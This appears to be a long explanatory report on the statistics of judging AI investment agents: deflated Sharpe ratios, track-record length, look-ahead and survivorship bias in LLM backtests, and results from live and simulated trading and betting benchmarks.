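If 100 managers have no skill, their measured information ratios over five years will still vary around zero by luck, with a standard error of about 0.45 (1 ÷ √5). The highest of the 100 will, on average, be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which is a ratio of about 1.1. A t-statistic of 2.5 would comfortably pass the usual significance test. A typical pension fund's search has about 100 eligible firms, so it isn't surprising that managers' good results tend to stop once they have been hired.

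Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this. It begins with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials would be expected to reach:

threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For 100 unskilled managers over five years, √V is 0.45 and the bracket comes to 2.53, which gives a threshold of 1.13. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the confidence with which the observed ratio, SR, exceeds the threshold:

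DSR = Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

In this formula, n is the number of returns, and all ratios are per period, for example per month. Skew is negative when a strategy's extreme losses are larger than its extreme gains. Kurt measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a bell curve. The usual pass mark is 0.95.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum track record length, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, had introduced earlier. It is the number of returns after which an observed ratio credibly exceeds some reference ratio, SR*:

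n = 1 + [1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²] × [z ÷ (SR − SR*)]²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. When returns roughly follow a bell curve and the ratios are small, the first bracket is nearly 1, leaving the basic t-statistic result solved for time.

The length of track record needed to show skill depends heavily on the Sharpe ratio a manager must beat. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) calculates that a manager with monthly returns and an observed yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 needs 2.9 years to show that the true ratio is above zero, but 11.4 years to show that it is above 0.5. Daily returns shorten the second figure only to 10.9 years, as Merton's argument would suggest, while moderately fat tails and negative skew lengthen it to 14.2. An index of equity hedge funds with a ratio of 0.68 needed 6.6 years to show a true ratio above zero and 93 years to show one above 0.5. Pension funds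 need the comparison with a positive ratio, because they could instead hold an index portfolio, which has a positive Sharpe ratio. The correction for skew also cannot detect a rare loss that hasn't happened yet.

AI agents make the number of trials larger and harder to know. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, compose trading strategies and test them on US shares from 2017 to 2021, and logged every trial. The best of the 102 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for simply holding the shares. But the threshold for that many trials was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated ratio was 0.86, below the pass mark. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares.

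Gencay could make the correction because the software recorded the whole search. A vendor's client normally sees only the best-performing version, and even a few dozen discarded versions can make its result misleading. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues say that no more than 45 variations of a strategy should be tested on five years of daily data. By the formula above, the best of 45 worthless strategies would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over that time.

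Trustees can avoid most of this problem by naming one system and one strategy in advance and counting only the results that follow. With a single trial, the results don't need to be discounted for having been picked as the best of many. Trustees would still have to wait until the record was long enough to show skill.

### Why asset allocation is the hardest case

Some managers can prove themselves much sooner than others, because they make more decisions. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", from 1989, expresses this as:

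information ratio = IC × √breadth

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the outcomes, and breadth is the number of independent decisions a year. Combining the fundamental law of active management with the formula for the t-statistic gives t = IC × √(breadth × years), so for a given IC, the strength of the evidence depends on the total number of independent decisions. A manager with an IC of 0.1 needs 400 decisions to reach a t of 2. A trading desk might make that many in a year or less, but an investment committee that makes two a year would need 200 years.

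Correlation can greatly reduce the number of independent decisions. If every pair of n decisions has the same correlation ρ, they count as only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred decisions count as about nine. Decisions in strategic asset allocation are even less independent, because one belief about, say, inflation over the next decade affects the weights of shares, bonds and property together. Using 44 agents to form that belief doesn't increase the number of independent decisions, since the fund ends up with one portfolio.

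Evidence accumulates slowly even for time-series momentum, which buys assets that have been rising and is among the best-documented sources of return. In Gencay's results, the strategy made 55% from 2017 to 2025 when applied to funds covering shares, bonds, gold and currencies, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same nine years.

An AI system could build a meaningful record fairly quickly in trade execution, more slowly in choosing shares, and hardly at all in setting a fund's long-term mix of assets. The decisions that matter most to members are generally the ones where a meaningful record is hardest to build.

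### Private assets and late prices

Everything so far assumes that reported returns are accurate. That is reasonable for listed shares, but for private equity, property and infrastructure, a fund reports appraised values, which are often months old and move less than market prices would.

Suppose smoothing makes each quarter's reported return equal to half the true return plus half the previous quarter's reported return. Over many years the average is about right, but the reported volatility is only 58% of the true figure. A portfolio with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.4 will therefore appear to have a ratio of about 0.7. If the trustees put that into the formula, the time needed to show that the portfolio beats cash seems to fall from 25 years to about eight, even though smoothing has given them no more evidence.

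Outdated prices can also distort the average return over shorter periods. In Florida's 2022 figures, they understated the loss by 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the yearly alpha that takes 64 years to detect. Such an error should reverse when the appraisals catch up, but a manager hired or dismissed in the meantime will get someone else's credit or blame.

The only result that doesn't depend on appraisals is the cash a private fund eventually pays back, and that takes ten to twelve years. If a pension fund let an AI system choose its private equity funds in 2027, it would have the final figures for the first batch in the late 2030s.

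### When the manager keeps changing

No AI model in use today will still be the obvious choice by the time its track record is long enough to show skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that trade US shares, includes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, 4.5 and 5.5, whose training data end eleven months apart. If a fund changes to a newer version about once a year, each version has only about a year of results. A model with an information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 0.5 after one year. That gives it about a 13% chance of passing a test that a model with no skill has a 5% chance of passing.

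Wang's figures show that a year of returns is too short to measure an agent's skill precisely. The 95% interval for an agent's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the formula predicts for a year of returns. A measured ratio of 0.5 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −1.5 to 2.5. The same model can also get different results by luck. Two runs over the same days ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best and worst models of 2026.

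Running a thousand copies of an AI at once would average out the luck that comes from randomness in its decisions, but not the luck that comes from the market, because all the copies would trade in the same one. A later model could trade the same year only in a backtest, and its training data may already include what happened.

A fund that wants a long record has to join the records of successive models, and whether that is valid depends on how similar their decisions are. The fund could test this by running the old and new models side by side, with only one of them managing money. Suppose each has a tracking error of 4 points. If their returns relative to the benchmark have a correlation of 0.98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.8 points a year, and a shortfall of 1 point a year in the new model would reach a t-statistic of 2 in about two and a half years. If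 the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 4 points and the wait is again 64 years. O'Connor finds the same pattern in comparisons of Sharpe ratios, where a decade of returns from two hedge funds with a correlation of about zero was far too short to show which was better.

An AI system's track record is most informative about a successor that makes almost all the same decisions, but a fund has little reason to switch to such a successor. Funds upgrade because they expect better decisions, which have to differ from the old ones, and the old record provides little evidence about how good those different decisions will be.

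Letting a new model inherit its predecessor's track record is more reasonable for narrow tasks. If a model only collects data and runs an optimiser, and people can check each step, a successor that passes the same checks can continue its track record. Inheritance is much harder to justify for a judgement like the choice of 6.2% above, where there is no right answer to check against.

A fund could instead keep one model for decades. The model's weights (the numbers that define it) would have to be public, so that the fund could run it on its own computers and no provider could withdraw it. The track record would then be continuous, but in 2056 the fund would be relying on a model from 2026, while its competitors presumably had something far better.

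Clients still treat an investment firm's track record as the firm's own after staff leave. Trustees could likewise credit the record of AI models to the organisation that selects, tests and supervises them. That seems reasonable, but the record would then mostly support trust in the organisation's people and methods, and would no longer do so if those changed.

### Scoring forecasts instead

Because returns take so long to show skill, evaluators might judge an AI system by a faster measure. The best-developed alternative is to ask it for the probabilities of many events that will be settled within weeks or months, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates in September.

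The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A related property is calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

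Forecasts can show skill much faster than investment returns can. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that about 350 settled forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 in Brier score over prediction-market prices, which reflect what people betting on the events believe. Detecting half that edge takes four times as many forecasts, or about 1,400. An AI agent can easily produce that many, so the fund only has to wait for the outcomes.

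AI systems now do well on such tests. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that day. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the leading agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did about as well as the market. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench draws its questions from prediction markets and databases of economic, financial and other statistics.

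In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that improving models are being compared with human scores from a single round in 2024. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Statistical power is also an issue. The institute could not reject equal accuracy for one leading system, but that doesn't show that accuracy was equal. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 54 questions would reliably reveal only an edge of about 0.05 or more.

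The correction for many trials applies here too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, made it for the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August and found that none had beaten the market price. This result matters for an active manager because an agent that simply repeats the market's price scores as well as the market but would earn no alpha. A fund's asset allocation doesn't depend on beating the market, so market-level forecasting would be a qualification for that work if it carried over to long horizons.

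A good overall score can also hide weaknesses. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks very good but requires no insight. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with the base rate (how often such events happen) on 3,000 prediction-market questions. An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its probabilities were off by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 for GPT-6 Astra. A fund that weighs a 10% chance of a severe loss against the size of that loss needs the 10% to be accurate.

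Forecast scores are most useful for ruling systems out. If events that a system rates 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, a hundred such forecasts are enough to show that it is overconfident. Trustees could reject it within months, which they could not do from its returns.

Good short-term forecasts are weak evidence of good long-term judgement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, research helped the agents most when somebody had already published the decisive evidence, such as a central bank's own guidance. When the published consensus was wrong, the agents tended to follow it. In one case, all the available forecasts overestimated a film's opening, so finding more of them couldn't correct the error. Pension funds' beliefs about the return on private equity over twenty years could be wrong in the same way, and it would take years to find out.

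Forecasts about the distant future can't show skill until their outcomes are known. In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on 38 near-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and found the two groups equally accurate.

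Short-term forecasts may barely test the beliefs that drive an allocation. The two earlier estimates for US growth shares were 6.2% and 8.2% a year, with a volatility of 20%. Over forty years, the gap between them would more than double the final value of an investment. A system using the lower estimate would put the chance of a rise next quarter at about 56%, and one using the higher estimate would put it at about 58%. It would take roughly 2,500 quarters to find out which was better calibrated.

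## Backtests of AI investors and why they mislead

A backtest can simulate decades of trading in an afternoon. Researchers feed a strategy past data in date order, record what it would have bought and sold, and calculate the return. Fund managers tested rules this way long before language models existed, and backtests always had problems. Language models add a new one because their training data usually covers the years being simulated, so they may already know what happens next when the test assumes they don't.

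### How a model already knows the answer

A backtest has look-ahead bias when it uses information that nobody had at the time. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an AI agent would have handled the crash of early 2020.

1. A developer trains a model on text that runs to the end of 2024. It includes thousands of articles about how share prices fell by a third in February and March 2020 and recovered by August.
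2. The researcher sets the simulated date to 14 February 2020 and gives the agent only prices and news from before that day.
3. The news mentions a new virus in Wuhan. In the training text, that virus goes together with a crash, so the model leans toward selling shares.
4. The agent sells. It explains that shares are expensive and that factory closures in China could disrupt supply chains, all of which the supplied documents support.
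5. Prices fall, and the backtest records an excellent decision.

Although the researcher dated every document correctly, the result is worthless as evidence of foresight because the model's weights already contained information about the crash. Even without explicit recall, a slight bias toward selling is enough to distort the result, and the agent's written explanation may not show it.

In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowledge of the future stored in a model's weights from leaks caused by badly dated inputs. A careless simulation may give an agent revised company accounts, corrected news stories, or the notes many agents keep on past trades before they would have existed. Researchers can look for such leaks by altering data from after a given date and checking that earlier decisions stay the same. That check can't detect anything stored in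 the weights, because the weights don't change when the data do. Telling the model to ignore later events isn't a reliable fix either, according to earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite.

This is a particular problem for pension funds, because they would most like to know how an agent behaves in a crisis, and crises are the periods people have written most about.

### Missing failures and repeated tries

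Survivorship bias comes from the choice of assets, not from what a model has read. If a researcher tests a strategy on the companies that are in the S&P 500 index today, the test leaves out those that went bankrupt and includes some that joined only because they had done well. Almost any strategy that buys shares looks better on such a list. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite older estimates of a distortion between 0.1% and 0.9% a year. The upper figure is about as large as the total cost of human failings in pension management.

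Subtler versions appear in research on AI trading. FinCon, a system from 2024, considered only shares with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined, so eligibility depended partly on articles published during the test period. CryptoTrade justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests covered 2023.

Repeated testing on the same data inflates the best result through luck, just as the best of a hundred unskilled managers looks skilled. FinMem, a paper on an AI system that trades single shares, chose the system's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test period.

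Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Gencay showed this by deliberately giving a strategy access to future data. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio test and another standard test for results that come from trying too many strategies. Those tests only guard against luck, so they don't detect the use of future data.

### FINSABER and the Tesla result

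The most thorough re-examination of earlier claims used FINSABER, a testing framework that Li and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. They tested FinMem and a second system, FinAgent, which reads price charts as well as news. Each system looks at one share at a time and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The original evaluations had covered only five or six shares for six months.

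Li and colleagues first reran the systems on four well-known shares over the same six months, from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's best-known result was for Tesla.

| Tesla, October 2022 to April 2023 | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as first reported | 61.8% | 2.68 |
| FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 0.93 |
| FinMem rerun with GPT-4o | 5.3% | 0.40 |
| ARIMA, a statistical forecasting method | 15.0% | 0.60 |
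| Holding the share throughout | −20.5% | −0.34 |

The reruns still did better than holding Tesla, which fell by a fifth, but most of the reported gain disappeared, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The drop can't be attributed to bias alone. Earlier papers had left out details such as trading costs, so Li and colleagues had to choose their own, and changing the underlying model evidently matters a great deal. Whatever the cause, a result that falls from 62% to 5% under such changes is too fragile to base an investment on. Tesla was also the stock on which FinMem looked best. In the original figures, FinMem made 36.4% on Netflix, less than the 43.1% from simply holding the share.

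Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004 to 2024, or as much of that period as each share had been listed. FinMem still beat holding Tesla, returning 42.2% a year against 37.8%, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. On Netflix it returned 12.6% a year, against 23.9% for holding the share. On Amazon and Microsoft, too, holding the share or following another simple method did at least as well as either AI system.

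These four companies are famous because they succeeded, so the longer test still had survivorship bias. The main experiment addressed this by using historical membership lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock exchange. Four procedures chose shares from those lists: one picked five at random, one favoured recent winners, one favoured shares with low volatility, and one used FinCon's own selection agent. Li and colleagues repeated the selection as the test moved forward in time. Over the whole period, each procedure chose between 63 and 91 different shares, and together they chose more than 100.

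When shares were chosen at random, holding them returned an average of 6.7% a year, while FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. The AI systems did best with recent winners, where FinAgent made 14.0% a year against 9.9% for holding. But FinAgent took erratic risks, and its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, against 0.38 for holding and 0.54 for ARIMA. Its alpha in that test was 6.6% a year, but luck alone would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time. Li and colleagues reported no statistically significant alpha for either system in any setting.

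Li and colleagues also conclude that the systems are too cautious when markets rise and too aggressive when they fall. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, holding shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. There is much less evidence for the claim about falling markets, because they count a year as a bear market only if the index lost at least 20%. In this period only 2008 seems to qualify, since the loss in 2022 was just under 20%.

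FINSABER doesn't remove look-ahead bias from the models themselves, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that any leak would have favoured the AI systems, so a fair test would make them look even worse. This is a reasonable argument for a negative result if remembering the period helps more than it hurts. But FinMem's Sharpe ratio in the bear market was −0.97, although GPT-4o's training text certainly covered the financial crisis, so having read about a crash doesn't guarantee that an agent will use that knowledge when deciding on one company's shares on a given day. A poor result therefore doesn't show that a backtest was free of look-ahead bias.

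The models in the reruns, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024 and are several generations old. FINSABER therefore provides little evidence of how well current agents invest. It is much better evidence that the earlier evaluations were unreliable, because a newer model doesn't make a six-month test on five famous shares any more informative. Neither system did a pension fund's job, since both made separate bets on single shares and never had to put together a portfolio.

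### JPMorgan's twenty-year test

An experiment at JPMorgan, the American bank, tested decisions closer to those a pension fund makes. Strategists led by Thomas Salopek built eight AI agents that shift money between shares and bonds as conditions change. They described the experiment in a note dated 9 July 2026, which Bloomberg reported the next day. According to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*, the agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort markets into economic regimes, such as stagflation (high inflation with weak growth) or "Goldilocks" (steady growth with low inflation), and set the allocation to suit each regime.

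PYMNTS reports in *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests* that all eight AI investors beat both a 60/40 portfolio and the bank's existing rules-based model. The best one earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over a simulated twenty years, with lower volatility, according to 李's Chinese account of the note, *AI基金经理更厉害？*.

The bank's strategists cautioned that the results came from historical simulations and didn't prove that AI could consistently beat the market. They warned against uncritically accepting overconfident AI judgements based on in-sample backtests, which test a system on the same data that shaped it. They were also "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, adds that the researchers couldn't rule out that the systems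 had essentially cheated.

The most obvious way for an AI investor to gain an unfair advantage in a backtest is to recall the period from its training data, and sorting markets into regimes makes this easy. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A model trained on later text can therefore classify the economy of February 2008 using information that investors did not have at the time.

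A little hindsight would be enough to produce the result. If the 60/40 portfolio earned 7% a year, an extra 0.7 percentage points a year would leave an investor with about 14% more money after twenty years. In 2008, a 60/40 mix of American shares and bonds lost about 20%. An agent that lost only 9% that year and matched the mix in the other nineteen would also finish about 14% ahead, with lower volatility. Partial recall of one crash could therefore explain the whole result, though this doesn't show that it did.

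That all eight agents won is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because they traded the same twenty years and their models had presumably read much the same history. Memory of that history would raise all their returns together. Even without such leakage, the evidence would be weak. If the best agent had a tracking error of 3 points, its expected t-statistic after twenty years would be about 1, before correcting for its selection as the best of eight.

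People who design rules by hand have look-ahead bias too. Anyone who wrote an allocation rule in 2026 knew about 2008 and would be unlikely to propose one that would have done terribly that year. But a written rule has only a few numbers, and a sceptic can ask where each one came from. At every date in the simulation, a language model can draw on what it has read, and nobody can list what it used.

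### Attempts to keep the future out

In principle, the cleanest remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the test begins. To simulate twenty years, researchers would need a series of such models, each with a slightly later training cutoff. This keeps later events, such as a crash, out of the models' weights if the text is dated correctly, but it often isn't, because people edit web pages long after publication. For commercial models, outsiders must rely on the cutoff the vendor states, which they usually can't verify.

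A bigger drawback is that the test no longer covers the system a fund would use. Far less digital text existed in 2006 than now, so a model trained only on that text would probably be much weaker than a current one. A better model might have done well in 2008 even if this one did badly. A good result would be encouraging, but the fund would have to assume that a quite different model would perform similarly. And when researchers use a later model for each later period, they can't easily tell whether a change in results came from the model or from the market.

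A cheaper approach is to keep the modern model and hide the names and dates, so that the agent sees "Company A" in "month 14" instead of Tesla in November 2022. This may work tolerably for a table of one company's accounts, but it works badly for asset allocation because the relevant facts identify the period. If house prices are falling, oil has dropped from a record high and a large investment bank has just failed, the month can only be September 2008. Researchers could remove those facts too, but then the agent would have little left to reason about, and the test would no longer measure the judgement that a fund wants from it.

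Some researchers try to reduce the influence of memory while the model is answering. Fin-CAD, a method from 2026, uses a prompt designed to elicit what the model has memorized about later events, then adjusts how the model chooses its words so that this information has less influence. Xu and colleagues point out that one step in the adjustment uses inputs from after the training cutoff, and that nobody evaluated a version with that step set in advance. Researchers also have no good way to confirm that such a method has worked. They can ask the model what happened to share prices in late 2008, but a wrong answer shows only that this question did not elicit the memory.

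The most dependable remedy is to test a model only on events after its training data end, and ideally to record each decision before anyone knows the outcome. The model can't have read about those events, so this removes look-ahead through the weights. But the test period is short. A model whose training data end in December 2025 has less than a year of clean history by December 2026, and that period may not include a crisis. Waiting longer helps little if the fund changes models every year or so.

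Xu and colleagues caution against treating a drop in a model's results after its training cutoff as a measure of how much it had been remembering, since market conditions also differed between the two periods. A forward test doesn't remove the other biases, because a developer can still run forty agents and advertise only the best one. Some forward tests also leave out trading costs, so an investor couldn't have earned the returns they report.

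### What published studies report

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the literature up to the end of September and found 80 AI systems that made trading decisions and had some test of the outcome. It counted how many papers described basic precautions against misleading backtests, such as a time-consistent split, which means developing a system on earlier data and testing it on later data.

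| Precaution reported | 19 systems collected by March 2026 | 61 systems added by September 2026 | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent split | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Survivorship controls | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How and when orders are filled | 11 | 36 | 47 |

About three papers in five therefore report each precaution. Most of the large improvement that the table seems to show within a few months may not be real. Xia and colleagues searched several databases for the first group and only one for the second, and they checked their coding of the first group more thoroughly. They warn against reading the difference as a trend.

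Xu and colleagues examined 18 papers, including those on FinMem, FinAgent and FinCon, for six threats to the validity of their backtests. None of the papers fully met the standard for the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, or the selection of the final version. Of the 16 papers where the model's memory mattered, 11 didn't address it at all. Because they chose the papers for comparison, not at random, these counts don't show how common the gaps are across the field.

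The two reviews differ most on survivorship, mainly because they count different things. Xu and colleagues found that 11 of 14 papers gave some rationale for their choice of assets or admitted a limitation. None reconstructed which assets were available at each date and accounted for those that later disappeared, as FINSABER does. Time-consistent splits also need to be interpreted with caution. They were a sound precaution for older statistical models, which learned only from the data that researchers gave them. But a paper can split its data perfectly at 2020 and still test a language model that was trained on text about both periods.

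Costs can matter as much as any of the biases. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce TradingAgents, a popular system in which several AI agents debate each trade. On five shares over one year, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Half of the 14 papers for which costs were relevant gave no information about them. Most of the tests were also very short. Of the ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

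## How AI agents have performed in live markets and long simulations

Tests on live or recent markets avoid the look-ahead bias that undermines backtests, but they last about a year at most, and often only a few weeks, which is too short to show what an agent would earn over forty years. Several of these tests recorded every decision the agents made, and these records are often more informative than the returns.

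### Returns that came from the market

Wang's November 2026 benchmark has some of the most detailed results. Each agent started with $100,000, chose among 56 large American companies, and could change its portfolio once a week. Wang tested six small and mid-size models in a total of 91 runs across three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026. The last period was at least partly new to every model. The returns below come from runs that hid company names and dates.

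| Average return | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

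Wang then worked out how much of each return came from exposure to the market and to three styles of share: small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha (the return left after accounting for these exposures), but this alone means little because a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14 points a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models as a group probably added nothing.

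Wang also tested the agents' individual trades, rather than a year's return, by comparing each of their 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these ranked at the 54th. The shares they sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days. The five models that traded regularly all favoured companies with good news, but the two models that Wang reran without headlines earned about as much as they had with them.

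For a pension fund, how much the agents held in shares matters more than which shares they picked. In 2022 all six models lost less than the index, mostly because they kept more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they were cautious at the wrong time. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March, and only 42% at the end of June. The index rose by more than two thirds between that low and the end of the year. A fund that rebalances to a fixed split, as Norway's does, would have been buying shares in March.

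This evidence comes from one crash, and Wang's instructions gave the agents no investment style or horizon. An agent told to invest for people retiring in 2060 might have behaved differently. Still, a fund that left the horizon out of its instructions could lock in a loss even though its members had decades to wait for a recovery.

### Two fleets of agents with paying users

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that members of the public set up and ran on two platforms, unlike Wang's agents, which traded in a replay. The researchers work for the company that built both platforms, but the results they report are not flattering.

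On the first platform, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, all using the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. They could buy 12 "memecoins", tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. The median account got back 0.49 times its starting money, and 16% made a profit. Users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the typical account did much worse than the accounts as a whole. Each trade cost 2.3%. At that rate, buying and selling with the whole balance fifteen times would halve an account through fees alone, so the result doesn't separate the model's judgement from the effect of fees.

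Fees account for much less of the losses on the second platform. Between June and August, users ran more than 500 agents there, mostly on a newer Qwen model. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price with borrowed money. Most accounts held a simulated $10,000 but traded at live prices. By 26 July the agents had lost a total of $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 without any fees. In a week in August, 15% of the agents that traded made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. The comparison covers only a week, and the human sample came from a leaderboard, which may overstate how well human traders do. But the simulation favored the agents, because it left out the cost of moving prices and closed failing positions later than the real exchange would have.

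The agents' main failing was the size of their bets. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by market volatility at the time. The median agent borrowed enough to hold five times its stake in every group, even though the most volatile markets moved almost six times as much as the calmest. With that much leverage, a 20% fall wipes out the stake. The exchange forced only 3.2% of positions to close because of such losses, but those positions made up 74% of gross losses.

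Better forecasts wouldn't have fixed this. Within a day, 43% of the positions were up by at least 3%, but nearly half of those still closed at a loss. A stronger model might not have helped either. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from live trading to several frontier models, they found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

Even the layout of a list changed what the agents bought. The software showed them the three cryptocurrencies that had risen most, and they chose the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. Whoever decides what a pension fund's agent sees therefore makes part of the investment decision, perhaps without knowing it.

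### The Kelly rule and a season of football bets

Bet sizing has a well-known mathematical solution, so it is a good test of whether an agent can apply what it knows. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a bankroll and had them bet on every matchday of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The agents had decades of past results and odds, could write their own forecasting software, and received new results as the season went on.

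The benchmark takes its name from John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 how much of a fortune to stake on a favourable bet in order to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked when the bet wins, the best fraction to stake is:

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) ÷ r

Suppose a bet has an even chance of winning and pays £1.20 profit per pound staked. The formula gives a stake of (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ 1.2, or about 8.3% of the bankroll. The table shows how much a £100,000 bankroll would be worth after 100 such bets, if 50 of them win.

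| Share of bankroll staked each time | Final bankroll |
|---|---|
| 4.2% (half the Kelly amount) | £136,500 |
| 8.3% (the Kelly amount) | £151,400 |
| 16.7% (twice the Kelly amount) | £100,000 |
| 25% (three times the Kelly amount) | £28,200 |

Every row uses the same good bet. At twice the Kelly amount, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by five sixths, so one of each leaves the gambler where they started. At three times the Kelly amount, the gambler slowly goes broke despite being right about the odds. Since nobody knows p exactly, professionals often stake a half or a quarter of what the formula recommends. In the example, if the true chance of winning were 45%, the bet would lose money on average, so the right stake would be zero.

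A fund that decides how much to hold in shares has a similar problem. For investments, the rule is approximately to divide the expected return above cash by the variance of returns. The two estimates for US growth shares from Ang and colleagues' trial run were 6.2% and 8.2%. If cash returns 3% and volatility is 20%, the lower estimate implies putting 80% of the money in those shares, and the higher one implies borrowing to hold 130%. No pension fund should follow the rule literally, because it has pensions to pay and isn't only trying to grow its assets. But the example shows how much damage a small forecast error can do when an agent bets the full amount the rule implies.

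All five models lost money on average over five runs each:

| | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so an agent could have kept almost all its money by betting the minimum. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the bookmakers and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season. That was probably the best decision any of the agents made, and it is similar to index investing.

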